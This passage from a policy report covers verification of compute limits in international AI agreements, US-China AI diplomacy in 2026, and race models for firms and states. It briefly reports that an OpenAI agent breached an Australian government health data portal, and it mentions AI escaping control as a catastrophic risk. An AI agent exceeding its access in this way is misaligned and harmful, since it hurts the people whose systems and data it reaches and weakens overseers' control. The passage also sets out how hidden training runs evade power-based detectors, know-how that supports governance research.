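**Checks on reported training runs** are the most technical part. A developer would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the result. They could also compare the declaration with physical measurements. Training usually proceeds in steps that many chips carry out in time with one another, which produces a regular rhythm in their power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that uses a power meter outside the chips to find this rhythm. It caught most hidden training runs within a day, even when the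 operator had declared that the chips were only running finished models. With the best method of concealment, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but the method needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A frontier run can last months, so a developer hiding one would have to avoid detection for much longer than a day.

The same approach may work closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work, with some of the training hidden inside declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a short code for all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched those codes.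 So far the device is a schematic design and the power measurements are research results, and neither is part of a working inspection system.

All these checks apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses the possibility that a state could work out a better training method on a small secret cluster and then use it in a large run at a monitored site. Inspectors might notice the new method if they read the training code, but they would have no code to read if the large run were also secret.

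**On-site evaluators** could learn things that no meter can measure, such as which training methods a developer is using and what the model can do, but only at laboratories they know about. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present and give written approval for any run above 10^22 operations. They would first check the code against a list of permitted techniques. The nearest existing arrangements are voluntary. The British and American safety institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators. Letting in officials from a rival power would be a much bigger step, because they might learn how to build the model.

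**Whistleblowers** could expose a secret project, because it would need skilled staff, some of whom may share the fears that led to the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Their draft agreement would cancel non-disclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are ready to use but might not work, because a government could pick a small team of loyal people. Some legal protection already exists, for instance for people in the European Union who report breaches of the AI Act, but it would not help an engineer at a secret military site in a country that punishes informants.

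These methods would probably work well against a company trying to train a frontier model in an ordinary data centre. They are weakest against a government that hides chips and chooses its staff carefully. The military exemption mentioned earlier would make such evasion easier, and even the strict draft would allow inspections to be less intrusive at sites sensitive for national security.

### What would follow a breach

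An agreement must include a quick procedure for dealing with suspected violations. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that failed, other members could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. The governing council could then order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

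This procedure has a serious weakness. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Miotti's draft has a similar problem, since both countries have a veto on the Security Council, to which members would report. The strict draft partly compensates by having each power run its own intelligence-based verification. But if either power found a secret project in the other, its remaining options would be pressure, sabotage or force, and threats of these are less believable against a nuclear-armed state than against a small country.

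Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputation. Concern for reputation could be enough in an assurance game, where neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other. It would be a poor basis for an agreement with a government that thought the danger was small.

Governments could use controls built into chips to punish violations without force. The chips would need regular approval from several states to keep working, so the other states could shut down a violator's data centres by withholding approval. Chips secure enough for this do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any use of such tools, because they could also be used for coercion.

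### How the limits would change or end

An agreement needs a way to tighten its limits quickly and relax them carefully. Miotti relied on a conference held at least once a year, which may be too slow if a new training method suddenly makes the limit too loose. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which either leading power could veto the change.

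Relaxing the limits is harder because states would have to agree on what counts as safe. Finke looked at the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He suggests limits for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. This postpones the hardest question while keeping restrictions in place. But companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race once it ended.

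States also want a way out. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state hand over or disable its AI chips. A great power that was leaving because it feared falling behind seems unlikely to give up its chips. An easy exit makes a state more willing to sign but gives the others less reason to rely on the agreement.

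### Why a fixed limit covers less each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Progress is uneven, and the same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models). The table shows how long it would take for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall below the thresholds in their draft. It includes other rates besides the published threefold estimate to show how much these times depend on the rate.

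| Yearly efficiency gain | From 10^25 operations to the ban at 10^24 | From 10^24 to the approval threshold at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The largest cluster that needs no monitoring, 16 H100 chips, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. At the threefold yearly rate, a little over four years of progress would let it do in a week what once took two years. Miotti's draft and the one by Scher and colleagues both set the ban at 10^24, but at this rate a run within that limit in 2025 could produce a system that would have needed about nine times as much compute in 2023. Over the five years that Finke recommends, the factor would be 243.

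The parties could lower the threshold each year to compensate, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today, at the threefold rate it would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Intelligence services can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but probably not one of 100.

This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If the restrictions worked, efficiency would improve more slowly than in the table. But research needs fewer people and chips than a frontier training run, so these restrictions, which are meant to preserve the compute limit, are also the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

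Open-weight models also weaken the limit, because a limit on training does not affect people who only run a published model. The best available guide to how soon such models catch up with the frontier is the gap between the United States and China, since several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Finke puts China about seven months behind, close to the six months that Scher and colleagues gave a year earlier. The delay for open-weight models could be shorter or longer, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies do not. Any such estimate also depends on the tests used to compare the models.

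If the delay is around seven months, governments that waited for a dangerous capability to appear at the frontier would have less than a year to act before anyone with suitable hardware could have it. Scher and colleagues accept that models already published will stay in use, and try to limit how much people can improve them by banning further training that uses more than 10^23 operations. That limit would also weaken as training became more efficient. A compute agreement could therefore delay a given capability by some years, and by longer if governments adopted it before dangerous models existed, but it could not prevent it permanently.

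### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The inspection regime that people most often have in mind is the IAEA's, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and its inspectors can interview operators in many countries. It also uses intelligence from member states to look for undeclared sites, as it did in North Korea and Iran. A system for AI chips could copy much of this, with registers, cameras and inspectors in data centres. Like enriched uranium, chips are expensive and hard to make.

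Trained models differ from uranium in that a thief can copy one and leave the original in place, so inspectors cannot detect the theft by counting what is left. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. The IAEA's main task is to inspect countries that have no nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to begin with the most advanced countries and their private companies. The treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles are a better precedent for inspecting the most advanced countries, although those missiles belonged to governments rather than companies.

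The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several failures. India and Pakistan built weapons outside the treaty, Israel is widely believed to have done so, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. Most people still consider the treaty worthwhile because there would probably be more nuclear states without it. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and by that standard an AI agreement with the same record would have failed. Someone mainly worried about accidents and misuse could be satisfied with an agreement that only made dangerous projects fewer and slower.

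## Why governments have not agreed

Any global agreement on AI would have to include the United States and China. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may train or release, partly because inspectors could not yet check such a limit reliably. Governments also expect to gain a great deal from building the most capable AI first. They distrust each other, disagree about the danger, and depend on the companies they would have to restrain. Even if a government overcame these obstacles, it could not promise that its successor would keep the agreement.

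### The prize for being first

Abraham and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how the prize affects two countries. The countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of AI development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, one country is certain to build AGI first and gains *A*. The other gains *B*, the value of using AGI it did not build, which is normally smaller than *A*.

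If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, somewhere between zero and a half. If either accelerates, both face an added risk, *c*, of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, and the game is an assurance game. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 16. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

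| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Only the first accelerates | 66 / 34 | 46 / 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 / 50 | 30 / 30 |

Trust matters even when the danger is large, as it did for the two developers in the earlier example. A country should hold back only if it puts the probability that its rival will hold back above 16/*c*, which is 53 per cent when *c* is 30 and 80 per cent when *c* is 20.

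Governments could also change the game by making it less bad to come second. Suppose that *c* is 10 and the two countries credibly promise to share the benefits of AGI, so that *B* rises from 20 to 60. The gain from accelerating alone then falls to 8, which is less than *c*, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that nobody reaches AGI. Until somebody does, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. If *C* is the return per round when both hold back and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone, two countries that each stick to one pace can both hold back stably when

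((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Under the formula, a higher chance of AGI arriving in each round can make an agreement either harder or easier to keep, depending on *c*. When *c* is 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. Holding back then has to yield at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent, and at least 6 more if it is 50 per cent. When *c* is 30, the expression is −14, so a country can keep to the agreement even if accelerating alone yields more per round than holding back, by up to about 1.6 at a 10 per cent chance and 14 at a 50 per cent chance.

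The countries could also threaten to accelerate permanently if either of them breaks the agreement. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries are better off in the meantime if they both hold back than if they both accelerate. But each country must be able to detect when the other cheats, and a country that reaches AGI in the same round in which it cheats escapes the punishment.

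Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until common knowledge of the risk allows them to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Even if the governments in Washington and Beijing were both privately alarmed, each might still speed up for fear that the other was not.

In the model, one country always builds AGI, so not building it at all is not an option. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that a real country might benefit from letting a rival go first and learning from its work, and that two governments with the same information may disagree about the risk.

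### Distrust and disagreement about the danger

President Trump has described AI as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that require care, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI.) In the same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such wide disagreement among American politicians about the danger makes it hard for other governments to predict US policy.

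President Xi's public position sounds more cautious. When he met Trump on 19 November, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and such a general statement is weak evidence of how much growth or military power China would give up for safety.

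The two governments have not even agreed on what they mean by a serious AI risk. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 proposed making this the first task for their talks. It wanted negotiators to agree on which situations count as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and argued that they could not discuss more complicated rules without common definitions. Such definitions would also be a first step towards the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues describe, although the governments could still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

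Distrust also makes accidents more dangerous. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power station by mistake may look like a weapon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Such an incident is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

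### The case for racing

Supporters of a race to AGI often accept that the technology is dangerous but think a rival's victory would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that sole control of it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world. It also assumes that the country's safety depends on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or is likely to.

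The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would win the AI race, abolish free elections and make its rule permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI's next decade was reportedly influential in American policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone who believes this can support racing while admitting that it makes an accident more likely. If the rival went ahead anyway, holding back would still leave some danger of an accident and would add the danger of living under the rival's rule.

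Those who favor racing also think a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety work and still finish first, while a one-month lead is too short for that. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a small lead could also quickly become decisive, which makes it more important to be ahead at that moment.

Racers also argue that slowing down AI could slow down alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Alignment researchers may need highly capable systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and to use as assistants. If so, a slower pace would reduce the danger by less than it seems. Racers add that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and that people should have these benefits sooner.

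These ideas have had official support in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

### The reply, and where the two sides part

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if the country is likely to win. They first accept the racers' assumptions and argue that racing still increases several kinds of catastrophic risk. A system could escape control, or a small group could use an obedient one to seize power. Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another, and competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Because these risks depend on substantially different assumptions, someone who dismisses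 one risk still has reason to worry about the others.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they point to the risk of war. A country that expects its rival to soon dominate it has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival cannot convincingly promise not to use its advantage.

Another objection is that AGI may not bring such an advantage. The losers of the race might be able to resist domination together and catch up later. The winner would then have taken on the extra risk for a much smaller prize.

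The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rival's choice is already fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. Supporters of racing expect these efforts to fail, or fear that the rival will agree not to race and then race anyway.

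The other disagreements fit into the model by Abraham and colleagues. Racers believe that *A* − *B*, the difference between coming first and second, is enormous. Their critics think it is smaller and that *c*, the extra danger from haste, is higher. The argument about alignment research is also about *c*, because haste adds less danger if researchers need the more capable systems anyway. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model cannot settle who is right. Under the model, though, a racer could consistently accept a large *c* if they feared a large enough loss from coming second.

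A modest lead is a weak argument for racing to gain time. Based on Finke's estimate, the American lead would provide about seven months. More racing might extend the lead, but it would also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

### Export controls alongside talks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racers as those who want to slow down their competitors but not themselves. Amodei favours only slowing competitors. He wants democratic governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together, while the United States keeps its export controls on China and seeks to coordinate with China on safety. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

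In this plan, export controls would protect the lead that American companies would partly give up by slowing down. Talks would deal with dangers that both countries want to avoid. A government could do both at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they restricted trade with each other's side while negotiating over missiles.

The Trump administration has kept limits on chip sales and opened talks, but has not agreed to slow down. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November was Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where customers can rent computing power.

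China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. China can retaliate in the same industry because it supplies minerals that chipmakers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month.

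Export controls may give China a reason to negotiate, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to do that, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, an eventual compute limit will be harder to verify.

It is also unclear whether an American lead makes agreement more likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to allow talks. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

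### Companies that governments depend on

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the choices of their companies and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. This simplifies the model but leaves out one of the main obstacles to an agreement. A government may have the legal power to restrain a company but be unwilling to use it because it depends on that company for growth, tax revenue or military strength.

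Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who sees the laboratories as part of the country's defences will probably see limits on them as a kind of disarmament. Companies can use the same reasoning for narrower purposes. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in the race against China.

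Nvidia's interests differ from those of the laboratories because export controls reduce its sales. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, attended the first two meetings that Trump and Xi held in 2026. Within the administration, Bessent had voiced disagreements with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. A foreign negotiator cannot treat such a government as a single player with one fixed set of payoffs.

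If companies influence a government, it may come to value being first as much as they do. A company's owners would receive much of the profit from being first, but a catastrophe would harm people everywhere. A country guided mainly by its leading companies would therefore speed up AI development in cases where a government that considered all the potential harm would not.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development, and Trump opposed it. The model's assumption that companies push governments to race fails here, since some companies wanted more restraint than their government did.

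### Changes of government

An agreement lasting decades would have to survive many elections. When Trump had about two years left in office, he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Personal trust between two leaders may help them reach an agreement quickly, but it cannot reassure either country about what the next leader will do.

American policy on AI has already changed with the presidency. Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report their largest models lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The same can happen to international commitments. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. A formal treaty would be more durable, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent to it.

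Elections can also bring in people who want stricter rules. The Republicans suffered setbacks in the midterm elections of November 2026, and Ansari was already demanding a pause. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. But governments also act on what they expect from a future American administration. They may prefer to wait if they expect it to be more cautious, or want to sign something soon if they expect it to be more hostile.

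### What governments have agreed so far

International meetings on AI have produced statements of concern but no binding limit on development. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of a similar summit in Paris. That August the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but gave neither the power to restrict developers.

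The US-China talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI discussions on 21 September. A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

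InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) observed that the White House announcement of the incident channel gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In his view, the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

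A working channel could prevent an accidental war, even if neither country slows down. Reporting could also build a shared record of accidents, which might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But reporting accidents doesn't restrict what a state can train.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he hoped the two sides would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing these tests would help the auditors under a conditional treaty, but it would not commit anyone to withhold a model that did badly in them.

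Before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could hold this view and still accept an incident channel, but a worldwide limit on training is the kind of rule he was rejecting.

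After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limit on military systems.

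Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding would cover more kinds of military operation but is vaguer. A commander might satisfy it by approving a whole campaign in advance, or might have to approve each strike. On either reading, it concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop a company or army from developing a more capable system.

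| Subject | Position of the United States and China, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed, with a first round in September |
| Warning each other of incidents | Agreed in principle, with no definition of an incident in the announcement |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed according to Bessent, with no written text |
| Limits on training or release | No agreement |

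It is not certain that the delegations held the exchange due by November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, stated that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that may have been the only exchange.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

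## Why caution costs a company more when its rivals do not share it

Companies could slow down without waiting for the US and Chinese governments, but a company that did so alone would give its rivals time to take its customers. If its rivals slowed down too, it would keep its place in the market. Economic coordination therefore reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution, although a careful company may still have to pay for tests and wait longer for revenue.

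A company that voluntarily pays for safety leaves its rivals as free to hurry as before. Regulation can make carelessness more expensive for them, and so can insurers, customers and contracts between companies. Economic coordination makes carelessness less profitable but, unlike a ban, still leaves companies the choice.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how cooperation on safety differs from price-fixing. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so an agreement to end it harms the public. A race to cut safety work can hurt both the companies and the public, so both can gain when it ends. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on price and quality. The difference is less clear when they agree to delay releases, because customers then wait longer for better products. This argument does not settle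 whether the law allows such an agreement.

### What a delay costs

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that did not accept such limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* also reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Open models were about four months behind closed ones. A company that releases a model late may lose a large part of the model's value because it has so little time to sell it.

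Caution may also put off investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount its shares for that reason, though it still raised $81.3 billion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will keep control through a special share, so unhappy investors could sell but would find it hard to force a change of course. Engineers who want to work on the newest models could also leave for a rival.

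A company must keep paying for computing power during a delay. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI, a rival that also supplies it with computing power, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion. Anthropic could still use the chips to serve older models to customers, and Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. It could therefore afford a six-week delay, and the greater worry is what its rivals would do in that time.

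Suppose a company is ready to release a model 13 weeks before its only rival has one as good. The model brings in an extra $300 million a week while it is the best available and $100 million a week once the rival matches it. Both models become obsolete 26 weeks after the company's planned release date. The company is considering six more weeks of safety tests.

| Who delays by six weeks | Weeks before release | Weeks ahead | Weeks level | Company's extra revenue |
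|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 13 | 13 | $5.2 billion |
| Only the company | 6 | 7 | 13 | $3.4 billion |
| Both | 6 | 13 | 7 | $4.6 billion |

Testing costs the company $1.8 billion if it tests alone, because it gives up six weeks in the lead, but only $0.6 billion if its rival has to wait as well. The dollar amounts are invented, but delaying alone costs a company more whenever it would earn more ahead of its rival than level with it.

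The six-week delay also uses up 46 per cent of the company's lead. If it stops developing later models during the tests, and both companies then work at the same speed, it will start the next round seven weeks ahead. A second delay would leave it one week ahead, and a third five weeks behind. If its researchers keep working on the next model during the tests, the company regains its full lead with the next release. A rule against releasing untested models therefore sets a company back less than a rule against training new ones, but it does less to reduce dangers inside the laboratory.

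*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives another way to value a lead. It models several laboratories competing for a commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other therefore has a 38.5 per cent chance of winning. A six-week delay lowers this to 36.1 per cent, an expected loss of about $24 billion if the prize were worth $1 trillion. But Gan set the value of a head start to reproduce an assumed pace of racing, so this is not a measurement of the real market.

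Losing ground may also make developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a short, simplified race led players to choose less safely. The finding was exploratory, and the experiment dealt with risks to the players themselves, not to outsiders.

### Why more firms can mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models how competition affects the way companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hit every company, but it delays AGI.

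When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. A simpler contest, where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, shows why. When two firms spend 5 units each, an extra unit raises one firm's chance from 50 to 54.5 per cent. When five firms spend 2 units each, it raises that chance from 20 to 27.3 per cent. Total spending is the same in both cases, but the extra unit adds more to a firm's chance when there are more competitors, so firms have a stronger reason to take it from safety.

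When more than a critical number of firms compete, the risk is so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose four equal firms race to build AGI. The first to succeed gets a prize worth 100 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 100. If the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent, even a firm certain to win the race can expect −20. With a one-in-four chance of winning, each firm can expect −50. A firm that drops out can expect −60 if the risk stays the same, so it gains by dropping out only if this reduces the risk by more than ten percentage points. If nobody raced, all four would get zero.

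This could explain why some company heads warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. It also gives them a selfish reason to support common rules, which Bueno de Mesquita says can relieve the pressure to keep up by sacrificing safety.

The NBER paper considers four kinds of policy, each of which can help in some circumstances:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms to race one another.
- Limits on resources such as compute make AGI arrive later. But below the critical number of firms, they can raise the risk of doom, because firms with more resources would have spent more on safety.
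- Commitment devices let a firm promise convincingly to be careful. Its rivals should then slow down too, which can leave everyone better off.
- A cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

### What depends on the assumptions

Much of this depends on whether a new firm adds resources to the industry. The NBER paper's finding about the number of firms applies when the industry's total resources are fixed, while Gan gives each new laboratory its own compute. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its starting scenario, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

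| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

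These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated. The 75 per cent is also an assumed starting point, not an estimate of the real risk.

Common limits can help in both models, but the models differ on what one careful firm can achieve. In Gan's model, if only one laboratory follows a common rule, the industry gets only part of the rule's benefit. That laboratory's rivals may slow down somewhat, or they may speed up if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory will be worth anyway.

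The firms in the NBER model also choose their strategy only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. When the shared risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can no longer sustain an endless race, and purely selfish firms can slow to a safe pace without government help. In between, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Racing at a negative expected value may therefore depend on firms being unable to respond to each other.

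*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* differ on how a greater danger affects firms. In the first paper's model, the winner takes everything, and a worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms race. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh, firms have continuing profits to protect, so the same danger gives them a reason to hold back. Companies that expect to earn money from AI for decades may therefore be easier to coordinate than companies that expect one final victory.

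### When companies can cooperate

For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work. Let *p* be the probability that its rival will do the same. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. It should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

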